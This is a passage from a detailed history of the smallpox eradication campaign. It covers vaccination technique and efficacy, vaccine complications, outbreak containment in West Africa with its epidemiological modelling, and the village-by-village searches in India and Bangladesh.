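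Even vaccinators who could not read learned to use the needle very easily. Vaccinators with poor results had often just been too gentle, so instructors told them to jab until they saw a trace of blood. In a well-organised campaign, one vaccinator could treat 1,000–1,500 people a day. Jet injector teams could seldom gather more than 2,000–3,000 people in a day, so the injector's extra speed was mostly wasted. By 1969 the needle had replaced it almost everywhere that vaccinators were giving only smallpox vaccine.

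*Lessons and Benefits* credits good vaccine and the new needle with a remarkable fall in smallpox even where campaigns were poorly run, especially in eastern and southern Africa. Reporting and supervision were improving at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the needle alone.

### The take and the scar

A successful first vaccination produced a reaction called a take. A pimple appeared on the third day, became a blister and then a pustule, and dried into a scab that fell off after about three weeks. A supervisor who returned on the seventh day could see whether the vaccine had worked. BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, was the only other vaccine in general use that left such a mark.

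Successful vaccination left a pitted scar, which let surveyors estimate what share of a population had ever been successfully vaccinated without relying on blood tests or official records. In Somalia, there was good reason not to trust the records. The country used domestically made liquid vaccine until 1966, when it vaccinated 194,000 people in a special campaign. According to *Somalia and Djibouti*, a 1967 study found that the vaccine took in only 14% of people vaccinated for the first time. In a scar survey the same year, 58% of rural people aged 15 or over had a scar, but no rural children under eight did.

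The Intensified Programme came to expect at least 95% of first vaccinations to take and at least 80% of people to have a vaccination scar. These standards helped only if somebody checked whether they were met. By the end of 1974, Somali teams had recorded nearly 3.5 million vaccinations, roughly one for every inhabitant, and in 1975 the national director reported that 85% of the population was protected. Later information put coverage at 60–80% at best in settled communities and 10–20% among nomads in the south.

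Scars were an imperfect sign of successful vaccination. The rotary lancet sometimes left a scar from bacterial infection even when the vaccine was dead. Some scars from successful vaccinations faded, although a 1982 investigation in Sierra Leone and Côte d'Ivoire found that 80% lasted more than 12 years. Scars also did not show when a person had been vaccinated.

### How long protection lasted

Nobody ran a controlled trial of smallpox vaccine. The best evidence that it prevented illness comes from households in South Asia where one member had smallpox and investigators checked the others for vaccination scars.

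| Place | Fell ill, no scar | Fell ill, with scar | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madras, India | 38 of 103 | 14 of 1,146 | 97% |
| Punjab, Pakistan (first study) | 33 of 45 | 6 of 190 | 96% |
| Punjab, Pakistan (second study) | 10 of 22 | 3 of 238 | 97% |
| Sheikhupura, Pakistan | 38 of 43 | 13 of 180 | 92% |
| Calcutta, India | 61 of 80 | 47 of 661 | 91% |

The true effect of good vaccine was probably larger, since some of the scars came from bacteria or from weak vaccine. But many vaccinated people in endemic areas had silent smallpox infections that renewed their immunity, so the vaccine may not account for all of the protection. The investigators also did not know how long ago people had been vaccinated, so these studies cannot show how fast protection faded. International travel rules were based on the assumption that protection was virtually certain for three years.

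The vaccine protected people better against illness than against infection. *The Future of Smallpox Vaccination* describes vaccinated household contacts who, like the carriers in Calcutta, had live virus in their throats but mostly did not fall ill.

Older records cover a longer period. From 1801 the foundling hospital in St Petersburg vaccinated infants at about a week old, and officials tracked them until they were 25. The city had 17 smallpox epidemics between 1826 and 1846. Of about 15,000 foundlings, 34 caught smallpox and one died. There was no unvaccinated group for comparison, but so few cases and deaths over so many epidemics suggest that protection, especially against death, often lasted well beyond three years.

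Evidence from patients also suggests that vaccination reduced the risk of death in people who caught smallpox despite it. In the Indian outbreaks of 1974–1975, vaccinated patients died far less often than unvaccinated ones, though age may explain part of the gap, because young children died most often and many were unvaccinated. People vaccinated many years earlier could still die of smallpox. *Serological Immunity to Smallpox in New South Wales, Australia* concludes that past vaccination probably protects against fatal infection, but that experts disagree on how long protection lasts. None of the studies behind the existing estimates was designed mainly to measure how long it lasts.

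Since eradication, researchers have had to rely on blood tests, and their results vary widely:

- *Robust Adaptive Immunity to MPXV in Older People* (2026) tested 23 people in Britain who said they had been vaccinated 70–80 years earlier. All had antibodies and T cells that responded to the mpox virus, a relative of smallpox.
- *Residual Immunity from Smallpox Vaccination and Possible Protection from Mpox, China* (2024) found antibodies able to block vaccinia in only 137 of 478 people born before 1980 (29%). The researchers did not know who had been vaccinated. Of 35 people they tested further, about 70% still had memory B cells, which can quickly produce new antibodies.
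- *Orthopoxvirus Zoonoses*, a review, describes a study in which memory B cells fell to a tenth of their peak and then stayed level for more than 50 years. When researchers revaccinated people after 22 and 48 years, antibodies rose twentyfold.
- *Mpox Virus*, another review, cites evidence that only half of vaccinated people still had enough antibodies for protection after 20 years.

T cells fade faster than antibodies. *Efficacy of smallpox vaccines against Mpox infections in humans* cites an American study in which the number of T cells halved every 8 to 15 years, which would leave roughly 1–10% after 50 years. In a Taiwanese study, T cells had fallen to the level found in unvaccinated people by 40 years after vaccination.

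These tests show that the immune system can remember vaccinia for a lifetime, but not how many of the people tested would survive smallpox, because nobody is exposed to it anymore. The eradication campaign lasted under eleven years and revaccinated people along the way, so protection only had to stay strong for several years.

### Harm from the vaccine

In the United States in 1968, complications from about 14.2 million smallpox vaccinations put 238 people in hospital and killed 9. First vaccinations were much riskier than later ones, with about 75 reported complications per million compared with 5. Milder complications often went unreported. A separate survey of doctors in ten states found more than three times the national rate of eczema vaccinatum, a severe spread of vaccinia, the live virus in the vaccine, across the skin of people who had or had once had eczema. Vaccinated people could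 pass the virus on, and 60 of the 126 Americans recorded with eczema vaccinatum had caught it from someone else.

Doctors could not predict who would develop encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain that followed about 3 in a million first vaccinations and killed about a third of the patients over two years old. They could sometimes foresee progressive vaccinia, which struck people with weakened immune systems. In these patients the vaccination sore on the arm never healed, and the infection usually spread until they died. The 1968 survey found 11 cases, mostly in people with serious illnesses such as leukaemia, and 4 of the patients died. In England and Wales between 1951 and 1960, 7 of 8 patients died. All were babies vaccinated before six months of age, and most had probably been born with undetected immune disorders.

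The strain of vaccinia also affected how often vaccination caused complications. The Tashkent strain, which the Soviet Union sent to India until 1966, caused 46 reported complications per million doses, compared with 17 for the strain that replaced it. Many other producers switched to the milder Lister strain, which 59% of laboratories were using by 1971.

In endemic areas, WHO told vaccinators to exclude only people who were severely ill, so that families would not blame the vaccine if the patient died. This was reasonable where variola major was still spreading. Routine vaccination was much harder to justify in countries that had no smallpox, and doctors there looked for safer vaccines. One that was later approved, modified vaccinia Ankara, largely cannot multiply in human cells and is suitable for people with weakened immunity. It takes two doses to produce an immune response comparable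 to that from one dose of the old vaccine.

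## West and Central Africa, 1966–1970: containing outbreaks instead of vaccinating everyone

CDC planned to eliminate smallpox from western and central Africa by mass vaccination. Teams of five or six would drive from place to place with jet injectors and vaccinate everyone who came to an assembly point, usually within 8 km of home. CDC's manual also called for a reporting system from the start. But in countries with a lot of smallpox, staff were to investigate only major or unusual outbreaks, and only when they had time. They would start investigating every case once vaccination had made cases rare.

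The region had 21 countries and about 111 million people. According to *Western and Central Africa*, another chapter of the WHO history, CDC had 13 months to prepare and did no surveys beforehand. Its staff assumed that smallpox persisted in the crowded cities and spread from there to the countryside. They later found that the cities had few cases and that the virus could persist in rural areas for a surprisingly long time.

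### Eastern Nigeria, 1966–1967

William Foege ran the programme in Nigeria's Eastern Region. In November 1966 he and two colleagues, David Thompson and Paul Litchfield, were training staff there while they waited for their vehicles and supplies. Early in December a missionary told them about smallpox in a small village, and they decided to use the outbreak as a training exercise. They borrowed transport and vaccinated people in the village and along the nearby roads. The outbreak ended within four weeks, after 19 cases.

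Missionaries in the region had their own radio network, so the team asked them to report any other cases. They reported two more outbreaks, of 14 and 5 cases, and the team stopped both within three weeks by vaccinating the patients' households and villages. Foege and his colleagues had expected far more outbreaks than they could handle, but they found no others in the area. The last recorded epidemic there had been in 1950, although few people away from the roads had been vaccinated since. The virus had arrived from northern Nigeria five months earlier and spread slowly south. In one compound, a group of dwellings around a shared courtyard, it had gone through four generations of cases.

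The team then concentrated on the places that had smallpox. An officer in each of the region's three provinces collected weekly reports from clinics and missions and radioed them to Enugu, the regional capital. Most cases were near the northern border, so the team started vaccinating there. By May 1967 staff had recorded 754 cases and 180 deaths. On 30 May the region seceded from Nigeria as the Republic of Biafra. Petrol became scarce and travel required special passes, but in June the teams still vaccinated in and around Enugu, the last place with known cases. Transmission seems to have stopped by the end of that month. Health workers investigated suspected cases in Biafra during the civil war, and none of the samples they sent to Geneva contained smallpox virus.

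In six months the teams had vaccinated about 750,000 of the region's 12 million people, or 6%. This became the best-known evidence for containment, but the 6% included far more people than the patients' contacts, because the teams also ran mass campaigns in infected districts. In the town of Abakaliki alone they vaccinated 46,500 people in a week. Most of the Eastern Region was also probably easy to clear. Older records suggested that its outbreaks usually started near the northern border and spread south, and that smallpox did not persist in most of the region.

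### The Abakaliki outbreak

After the mass campaign in Abakaliki, a survey found that vaccination had worked in 88% of the population, but smallpox still broke out in the town. *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox* (Lane, 2006) lists this outbreak among the events that made CDC doubt whether mass vaccination alone could eliminate the disease.

Of the 32 patients, 30 belonged to the Faith Tabernacle Church, which had 120 members in a town of about 31,000. The church refused vaccination, though some members had been vaccinated before they joined. *Modelling and Bayesian analysis of the Abakaliki Smallpox Data* (Stockdale, Kypraios and O'Neill, 2016) reanalysed the original records, which give each patient's compound, religion, vaccination status and first day of rash. The patients lived in nine compounds, and the records also show who else lived there.

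| Residents of the nine compounds | Number | Caught smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| Church members, unvaccinated | 39 | 25 (64%) |
| Church members, vaccinated | 35 | 5 (14%) |
| Other residents, unvaccinated | 16 | 0 |
| Other residents, vaccinated | 161 | 2 (1%) |

None of the 16 unvaccinated residents from outside the church caught smallpox, although they lived in compounds with patients. The numbers are small, but they fit the original investigators' conclusion that the virus spread mainly within families. Church members also visited one another often and had less contact with their other neighbours.

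Stockdale and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate who had infected whom. Two patients infected several people each, while most of the others infected no more than one. On day 25 of the outbreak, four people moved from the worst-affected compound to another. Two of them developed smallpox, and one probably infected several people in the new compound.

The model's estimate of R0 was about 8, with a 95% interval of 4.3 to 11.6. According to field reports, patients rarely infected more than two or three others. This number is lower because R0 is how many people a patient would infect if the supply of susceptible people were unlimited, whereas patients in Abakaliki lived among a few dozen relatives and neighbours and soon ran out of people to infect.

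Nobody recorded when the authorities began to isolate patients. The model's estimate is about day 50, and the last patient's rash appeared on day 76. The researchers assumed that isolation cut the time a patient with a rash could infect others from 16 days to 2, which would have lowered the reproduction number from 8 to about 1.5. That is still above 1, but by then few susceptible people were left in the compounds, and the virus could not sustain itself in the wider town, where most people had been vaccinated.

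The researchers then simulated the outbreak with different starting dates for isolation. There were 24 cases on average when isolation began on day 50, 44 when it began on day 100, 64 when it began on day 200, and 86 without isolation. So isolation probably prevented most of the potential cases, but even without it, smallpox would have reached well under 1% of the town. If anything, the simulations overstate the risk to the town, because about a fifth of the simulated patients lived outside the nine compounds, while all the real patients lived inside them.

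A smallpox outbreak in a village of 300 people in Dahomey, now Benin, died out without intervention after just 28 cases. It had already ended when Ralph Henderson of CDC and Maximilien Yekpe of the Dahomey health service investigated in August 1967, ten weeks after the first case. Only 54% of the villagers and 15% of the children had vaccination scars. The patients lived close to one another, even though people moved freely around the village.

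### Older versions of the method

Containment predated the campaign in West and Central Africa. In the late nineteenth century, when many parents in Leicester refused to have their children vaccinated, the city relied on isolating patients in smallpox hospitals and tracing and quarantining their contacts. Epidemiologists still call this the Leicester method, according to *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics*, and Zhdanov recommended it to the World Health Assembly in 1958. Shortly after the Second World War, the British doctor C. W. Dixon faced a large outbreak in Tripolitania, in what is now Libya, with very little vaccine. He told his workers to vaccinate everyone in the tents that had cases, and people in the surrounding tents only if there was vaccine left over. The outbreak soon ended. According to Lane, Dixon coined the term "ring vaccination".

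The CDC teams combined these approaches with an active search for cases. Lane's description of the method, with some details from Shafa (1973), in *Control of Smallpox Epidemics by Surveillance*, comes down to seven tasks:

1. **Search.** Staff showed pictures of smallpox patients in markets and schools and asked whether anyone had seen someone similar. Village leaders often knew more than the clinics did.
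2. **Isolate the patient.** This usually meant keeping the patient at home, with no visitors and with family members providing food and care.
3. **List the contacts.** Many CDC staff had done this before, as investigators of sexually transmitted diseases in the United States.
4. **Vaccinate the contacts,** within about three days of exposure if possible. Teams often returned at night to find people who had been at the market or in the fields.
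5. **Watch the contacts** and isolate anyone who developed a fever. Shafa recommended 18 days of daily visits.
6. **Vaccinate a second ring,** often the rest of the village, in case the team had missed a contact or a vaccination had failed.
7. **Find the source.** Somebody had infected the patient 7–17 days before the rash appeared. Finding that person could lead to outbreaks that nobody had reported.

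Few teams did all of this. According to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, they usually vaccinated only in the middle of the day and missed anyone who was away, including some household contacts. In Africa and South America this was usually enough to end an outbreak, though sometimes only after several more generations of cases. Keeping patients at home was better than sending them to hospital. Hospitals had no treatment for smallpox, and because so few isolated patients properly, programme staff called them "smallpox transmission hospitals".

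### Why such rough work could succeed

Containment depended first on the rash, which villagers could recognise from a picture. Carriers without a rash seem to have infected almost nobody, so a team that found everyone with one had found nearly everyone who was spreading smallpox.

The timing of transmission also helped. In *Infectiousness of smallpox relative to disease age*, Nishiura and Eichner (2006) studied 223 pairs of patients in which one was known to have infected the other. They estimated that 91.1% of transmission had happened by nine days after the fever began. A team that arrived two weeks after the first patient fell ill was too late to prevent much by isolating that patient. But many of the people that patient had infected were still incubating the disease and felt well. The team could isolate them as soon as they developed a fever, and vaccinate the people they might otherwise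 infect, as well as anyone exposed in the last few days.

Because smallpox spread mostly through close contact, teams seldom had to look far for the people at risk. Researchers in India placed dishes of culture medium around hospital patients and detected the virus only within six feet. Travellers brought smallpox into Europe 47 times between 1950 and 1971, and on 13 of those occasions they infected nobody. Shafa estimated that an infected person usually infected no more than two to five others.

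The same teams also vaccinated children against measles, with much less success. Investigators had trouble working out who had infected whom with measles. In densely populated cities, a mass campaign cut measles cases by about half for only one year. In less densely populated areas, the reduction lasted two years before cases returned to their previous level.

Although the rash was visible, someone who would report it still had to learn of the case. Families in West Africa often hid patients because they had learned that people sent to smallpox hospitals tended to die there. In Togo, officials once kept village chiefs under arrest until their people accepted vaccination, and villagers fled or fought the police. Searchers also had to rule out other diseases. Of 215 people they found with fever and a rash in Togo in 1969, 83 had smallpox.

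### When isolation alone is enough

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out a general test. Let θ (theta) be the share of transmission that takes place before people have symptoms or from people who never develop any. If every patient goes into perfect isolation as soon as symptoms appear, only this early transmission remains, and each patient infects R0 × θ others. The outbreak shrinks if this number is below 1, which means that

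θ < 1/R0.

In other words, isolation can succeed by itself only if patients infect, on average, fewer than one person each before they become ill.

Real isolation misses some patients and leaks. If it prevents a share ε (epsilon) of the transmission that happens after symptoms appear, the average patient infects R0 × θ people before symptoms and R0 × (1 − θ) × (1 − ε) afterwards. Added together, this is

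R0 × (1 − ε + εθ).

Fraser and colleagues estimated R0 and θ for four diseases. The right-hand column follows from their values of R0.

| Disease | R0 | Transmission without symptoms (θ) | θ must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 | Under 11% | 25–50% |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20%, counting the rash as the first symptom | 10–25% |
| HIV | Up to about 5 | Over 80% | 20% or more |
| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 30–50% | 5% or more |

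SARS passes the test comfortably, which helps explain why health authorities managed to stop it in 2003 without a vaccine. Smallpox is a borderline case because the answer depends on when isolation begins. With an R0 of 5, θ must be below 20%. Nishiura and Eichner estimated that 2.6% of transmission happens before the fever starts, so if families isolate patients at the first sign of fever, each patient infects 0.13 others. If they wait until the third day of fever, 23.7% of transmission has already happened, and each patient infects about 1.2 others, which is slightly too many. The Abakaliki model is more encouraging. Stockdale and colleagues estimated that each patient there would infect 0.53 people before the rash, even with plenty of susceptible people, although the upper end of their range was 1.36.

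Small failures in isolation can also keep an outbreak growing. Suppose that R0 is 5, that 20% of transmission happens before the rash, and that isolation prevents 90% of the rest. Each patient still infects an average of 5 × (0.2 + 0.08) = 1.4 others. Fraser and colleagues concluded that 90% isolation could not guarantee control of smallpox, but that isolation combined with contact tracing could, even at the highest plausible R0. Their model assumed that health workers traced every contact of an isolated patient immediately, which no team in Africa could do, but it did not include vaccination, which the teams had.

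The review *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) calls R0 and θ a useful rule of thumb and discusses many other factors. Two of them favoured the smallpox campaign. Smallpox had distinctive symptoms, which made cases easier to find, and a long gap between one infection and the next, which gave health workers more time to trace contacts.

### A new strategy and the last cases

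By June 1968 teams were working in 19 countries and had vaccinated about 40 million people. Foege, who had moved to CDC's headquarters in Atlanta, now proposed that programmes give priority to finding and containing outbreaks. He wanted to start in September and October, when smallpox was least common. There were few chains of infection then, so a small effort could prevent many cases in the following dry season. Research in Asia supported his proposal. In one Indian district that officials classified as heavily infected, no more than 1% of the villages had smallpox at any one time.

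In July, all the countries with endemic smallpox except Nigeria adopted Foege's plan, "eradication escalation". Nigeria chose to finish its mass vaccination campaign first because of the civil war. Reported cases rose from 197 in August to 289 in September as searchers found outbreaks that would otherwise have gone unreported, then fell steadily. Active searches found 5% of known cases in the first half of 1968 and about two thirds in October and November.

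By January 1969, two years after most programmes had begun, smallpox was endemic in only four of the 21 countries: Dahomey, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Togo. Seven of the other 17 had reported no cases in 1966, so not all of them had needed clearing. Sierra Leone and Togo had their last cases in May 1969, and Dahomey in September.

The final outbreaks occurred largely where mass vaccination had missed people. In south-eastern Togo, 40% of the population was still unvaccinated after two intensive campaigns. In April 1969 staff discovered eight outbreaks there, with 47 cases. The health worker who should have reported them had abandoned his post in January. Teams vaccinated 45,000 people in April, and police and soldiers helped enforce the measures. The last cases occurred less than three weeks after staff discovered the outbreaks.

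Nigeria seemed free of smallpox after July 1969. On 21 March 1970, as staff were leaving for a party to celebrate the end of smallpox in the region, a 14-year-old girl entered a hospital in Kaduna with the disease. She came from Amayo, a town 400 km away, where searchers found 48 more cases, and another 12 in neighbouring villages. The virus had been circulating in the area since early 1969, mostly in communities of 300 people or fewer, and families had hidden cases. One village chief denied any cases until his granddaughter walked out of the house covered in sores. Cases then appeared in the city of Ilorin and in and near Lagos. The last patient fell ill in May 1970, about twenty months after the new strategy took effect, rather than the nine months given in the WHO history.

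### Did containment replace mass vaccination?

Foege and his CDC colleagues Donald Millar and Michael Lane argued for the new strategy in a 1971 article. In 2006 Lane still argued that the shift away from mass vaccination had greatly sped up the campaign. Cases fell sharply after the searches began, even compared with the seasonal average for 1960–1967. He noted that seven of Sierra Leone's 13 districts were free of smallpox before mass vaccination was due to start there, and that Mali eliminated the disease after vaccinating only 51% of its people.

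*Smallpox and its Eradication*, the WHO history, instead concludes that mass vaccination "probably played the more decisive role" in this region. By the time the containment strategy began in late 1968, teams had vaccinated about 60 million people, more than half the population and a much larger share in the worst-affected areas. The pace of vaccination then increased. Northern Nigeria, the main remaining source of infection, did not adopt the strategy. Most other African countries also eliminated smallpox surprisingly quickly, largely through mass vaccination. The book's conclusion carries some weight because WHO's staff, including Donald Henderson, had often cited western Africa to persuade other countries to adopt containment.

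Some of Lane's examples are weaker evidence for containment than they appear. He counts northern Nigeria among its successes, although teams there contained outbreaks only where they had already completed mass vaccination. Mali had given about 2 million vaccinations between 1962 and 1966, in a population of about 5 million, though heat had spoiled some of the vaccine. Sierra Leone is better evidence for his view, because smallpox disappeared from whole districts before the mass campaign could have had much effect.

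A simple formula shows how the two methods work together. If a share *v* of the population is immune and containment prevents a share *c* of the remaining transmission, each patient infects

R = R0 × (1 − *v*) × (1 − *c*)

others. To bring this below 1, containment has to prevent more than 1 − 1/(R0 × (1 − *v*)) of transmission. The table gives the result for an R0 of 5, which is within the usual range that Gani and Leach gave in *Transmission potential of smallpox in contemporary populations*, and for the Abakaliki estimate of 8.

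| Share of people immune | Containment needed if R0 is 5 | Containment needed if R0 is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Over 80% | Over 88% |
| 30% | Over 71% | Over 82% |
| 60% | Over 50% | Over 69% |
| 75% | Over 20% | Over 50% |

With an R0 of 5 and nobody immune, containment has to prevent more than four fifths of transmission, which would be difficult for a team that arrives weeks late and misses people out in the fields. If 60% of people are immune, preventing just over half of transmission is enough. In most of western and central Africa, mass vaccination had probably brought immunity to about that level or higher by the end of 1968, which would explain why imperfect containment worked so well. Immunity also meant fewer outbreaks, so teams had more time for each one.

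Mass vaccination could raise average immunity above the threshold and still miss whole communities. In Togo, a national survey in January 1969 found that 86% of people were immune, but smallpox was still spreading in the south-east. Further mass campaigns might eventually have reached the remaining groups, but the teams found them by searching for cases.

Eastern Nigeria is the hardest case to fit into the table, because immunity there was fairly low. The formula treats R0 as fixed, but people in scattered villages met fewer others. If a patient there would have infected only two people, containment had to prevent just over half of transmission even with nobody immune. The formula also treats *v* and *c* as separate, but vaccinating a patient's neighbours raises immunity where the virus is about to spread, so each dose prevents far more cases than one given at random. This is the best argument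 for containment, and it helps explain how the teams succeeded after vaccinating only 6% of the region.

In Indonesia, three districts of West Java happened to try different approaches. Bogor used containment alone, Bandung combined it with vaccinating people whom earlier campaigns had missed, and Tjirebon vaccinated these people first and then turned to containment. According to Lane, the results convinced the Indonesian authorities that containment was superior. But the comparison covered only three districts, which may have differed in other ways, and it tested how to eliminate the remaining smallpox in a population that had already received a lot of vaccine.

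The dispute returned in 2002, when American researchers feared a terrorist attack with smallpox. Edward Kaplan and colleagues built a model in which mass vaccination worked better than containment. They assumed that health workers would find only half of the contacts and that people could spread the virus before they had symptoms. Lane objected that these assumptions did not match field experience, and Fraser and colleagues also thought the model assumed far too much early transmission.

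The assumption about contacts was more realistic for some of the places where smallpox remained after 1970. Bangladesh, India and Pakistan had higher immunity than most of Africa, but the simple containment methods that had worked in Africa made little difference there at first. People in these countries lived closer together, travelled more and were less likely to isolate their sick.

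## India and Bangladesh, 1972–1975: searching for every case

East Pakistan, which became Bangladesh in December 1971, had about 430 people per square kilometre, yet simple containment cleared it of smallpox in eight months. According to *Bangladesh*, a chapter of the WHO history, a few surveillance teams began investigating every reported case in January 1970. Malaria workers, who already visited every house every two weeks, reported suspected cases to them. The teams vaccinated patients' households and a few around them, and they contained the last known outbreak in August. The timing helped, because smallpox spread slowly in those months and the last epidemic had peaked two years earlier. Containment could therefore work in a crowded place, but when smallpox came back in 1972, similar methods failed for three years.

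### How refugees brought smallpox back

Civil war broke out in March 1971, and about 10 million people fled to India. India's health ministry told state governments to vaccinate them all against smallpox, but not everyone was vaccinated at Salt Lake Camp near Calcutta, which held 200,000–300,000 refugees. Smallpox probably arrived from nearby villages in November, and the camp's health staff recorded the cases as chickenpox. On 19 January 1972 an American epidemiologist noticed what looked like smallpox in television footage of the camp. He telephoned CDC, which alerted WHO, and health workers began isolating patients on 23 January. By then about 50,000 refugees had left for home in crowded trucks, at the time of year when smallpox spread fastest.

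*Bangladesh* estimates that vaccinating the refugees in the camps would have prevented 223,000 cases and more than 40,000 deaths. The 223,000 cases are all those in the country from 1972 to 1975, so the estimate assumes that nobody else would have brought the virus back. That assumption seems optimistic, since people constantly crossed the border and the neighbouring Indian states had severe epidemics in 1973 and 1974.

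### Why simple containment stalled

Teams in both countries usually isolated the patient and vaccinated the 20–30 nearest households. *India and the Himalayan Area*, the history's chapter on India, reports that, as in Africa, teams missed people because many were out during the day and some hid. They also missed relatives and friends who visited the sick, as custom required, and carried the virus home. Health staff also often concealed cases from their superiors.

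High vaccination coverage left many susceptible people living close together. In Matlab, a rural area of East Pakistan, 81% of people had vaccination scars in 1967. If coverage was the same across East Pakistan, about 80 people per square kilometre had no scar. Yet smallpox had spread slowly in Matlab, where 13 of 30 outbreaks consisted of a single case, and most outbreaks that investigators could trace had come from large cities. After 1971, war, floods and famine repeatedly drove hundreds of thousands of people into city slums and back to the villages.

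The virus also travelled far in India. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* reports that 18% of the outbreaks traced in 1974–1975 had come from another state. In Ethiopia, only 2% came from outside the region.

### Searching, rewards and guards

*A Chronology of Progress, 1967-1980* places 90% of 1973's smallpox cases in a tenth of the territory of Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India and Pakistan. That summer, Indian and WHO staff decided to look for cases in every village instead of waiting for reports, and the first searches began in September.

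Ordinary health workers left their other duties for about a week at a time to search for cases, usually covering one village a day. They showed people WHO's recognition card, which had a picture of a smallpox patient, and asked whether anyone had seen a similar rash in the past two months. They questioned headmen, schoolchildren and customers in tea-shops, and visited a few houses in different parts of the village. They began visiting every house in late 1974, when there were fewer cases. In April 1975, 115,000 workers searched all of India.

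After the first search, supervisors reported that workers had visited 90% of villages. Separate teams checked and found that the workers had visited fewer than half. From then on, independent assessors checked 5–20% of places after each search, and workers had to search an area again if they had covered less than 85% of it.

Most Indian states also offered 50 rupees to anyone who reported an unknown outbreak, at a time when some workers earned 10 rupees a day or less. At first few people heard about the reward, because health workers wanted to claim it themselves. Officials solved this by also paying the health worker who received the report. Bangladesh had the same problem and solved it the same way. After India's last case the reward rose to 1,000 rupees, four months' wages for a labourer, and somebody smuggled in a patient from Bangladesh to claim it. In 1974–1975 searches uncovered 62%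 of India's outbreaks and reports from the public uncovered only 8%, although the public later reported nearly half of the outbreaks in Somalia.

Staff began judging progress mainly by a list of active outbreaks rather than by the number of cases, so supervisors could see where they still had work to do. A village or city neighbourhood stayed on the list until four weeks, later six, had passed since the last patient fell ill and a team had searched it again.

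From August 1974, Indian teams had to list by name everyone in the 500 houses around a patient, or 1,000 houses in a city, and keep returning until they had vaccinated them all. Teams nailed shut all but one door of the patient's house. Four local people guarded that door in shifts, vaccinated visitors and brought food. The teams paid the guards only when the job was over, and dismissed all four if a supervisor found the door unguarded.

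Beggars could not afford to stay indoors, and some walked from village to village while they had smallpox. Senior officials refused to feed and house them because they feared having to support thousands more. Stephen Jones, an American epidemiologist, spent 1,800 rupees to feed and house one family anyway. The programme later did the same for hundreds of families.

### Targets for each step

In mid-1974 the Indian programme set standards for finding and stopping outbreaks.

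| What staff measured | Target | What it tested | Result in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from the first case to discovery | No more than 14 days in 75% of outbreaks | Whether searches and reports worked quickly | 38% in late 1973; 60% and 53% in the two halves of 1974; 67% in early 1975 |
| Time from discovery to the start of containment | Ideally none | Whether teams had staff and transport ready | Under 10% of outbreaks waited three days |
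| New cases after discovery | None after 17 days | Whether teams had vaccinated everyone at risk | Cases after 20 days in 25–30% of outbreaks in 1974 and 5% in 1975 |

The 17-day limit gave teams a few days to find and vaccinate contacts, and the contacts another 7–12 days to become immune. A case after that meant the team had probably missed somebody. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* gives the limit as 20 days, and Indian instructions from December 1974 used 21. Staff were also supposed to identify the source of 90% of outbreaks, but many investigators just wrote "sporadic".

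India never met the 75% target, and Bangladesh reached just over 70% in 1975. The targets were still useful because supervisors investigated the reason for each late discovery. From early 1975, a senior epidemiologist also examined every outbreak in which cases kept appearing.

### The epidemic of 1974

In the week before the October 1973 search, Bihar reported 134 cases and Uttar Pradesh 354. During the search, workers found 3,826 cases in Bihar and 5,989 in Uttar Pradesh. October was normally a quiet month for smallpox, so the programme had far more to contain than anyone had expected.

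Bihar's monthly total of smallpox cases rose from 4,816 in January 1974 to 35,626 in May. Airline and railway workers went on strike, petrol ran short, and drought and then floods sent people across the state in search of food. In May, searchers found 1,479 cases in the steel city of Jamshedpur. Migrant workers who caught smallpox there had gone home with a fever and started some 300 outbreaks in 11 Indian states and Nepal. India recorded 188,003 cases in 1974, more than twice as many as in 1973. At a death rate of 16.6%, that means about 31,000 deaths.

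Most of the rise in reported cases during 1974 must have been real, because workers had been searching Bihar regularly since October 1973. But better reporting does make comparisons with earlier years unreliable. In 1967 India reported 84,902 cases, of which 31.2%, or about 26,500, were fatal. Early reports came mostly from hospitals, which saw the worst cases, so the reported death rate fell as reporting became more complete. If the true death rate in 1967 was the same as in 1974, those deaths imply about 160,000 cases, and officials presumably missed many deaths too. The 1974 epidemic may therefore have been no worse than the one in 1967.

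In Bangladesh, a later survey of pockmarks allowed researchers to estimate how many cases there had really been.

| Year | Reported cases | Estimated cases | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 10,754 | 91,415 | 12% |
| 1973 | 32,711 | 81,906 | 40% |
| 1974 | 16,485 | 33,390 | 49% |
| 1975 | 13,798 | 16,628 | 83% |

Reported cases tripled between 1972 and 1973, while actual cases probably fell by a tenth.

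### Pressure to return to mass vaccination

Officials did not have those estimates at the time. In the spring of 1974, India's Director-General of Health Services advised Bihar's health minister to withdraw staff from infected areas and vaccinate everyone in areas still free of smallpox. The minister began to do so. M. I. D. Sharma, who was responsible for the smallpox programme, flew to Bihar with the national health minister, Karan Singh, and the order was dropped.

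In June the state minister again argued for mass vaccination, and senior staff could not change his mind. Then a district doctor remarked that when a house caught fire in his village, people put water on that house and not on all the others, and the minister gave the staff one more month.

His doubts were reasonable, since some of the programme's own epidemiologists wondered whether containment could work in so large an epidemic, and senior staff were counting on the monsoon to slow the virus. The programme also received money from Sweden and US$900,000 from the Tata company, which ran Jamshedpur's steelworks, and it planned to double its 50 special epidemiologists. India's active outbreaks fell from 6,401 at the end of June to 343 at the end of November.

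The season explains part of that decline, but outbreaks kept falling through the winter, when smallpox normally spread faster. Only 113 were left at the end of February 1975. The disease had not run out of people to infect either, except perhaps in some villages, since recorded cases amounted to only 0.2% of Bihar's population. This is good evidence that the stricter containment worked.

Officials in Bangladesh had the same argument in 1975. The Secretary of Health and WHO's own representative there both demanded mass vaccination, and the Secretary sometimes ordered a district's staff to stop all other work and vaccinate everyone within days. Vaccinators in the town of Bogra needed three house-to-house campaigns to reach 93% of people. A fair then opened, drawing more than 20,000 visitors a day, and outbreaks spread across the district. The Secretary also made senior staff promise to resign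 if any cases appeared after a certain date, which led staff to hide cases. A 1976 survey found that 91% of the population was immune, so more mass vaccination would have added little.

### The last cases of variola major

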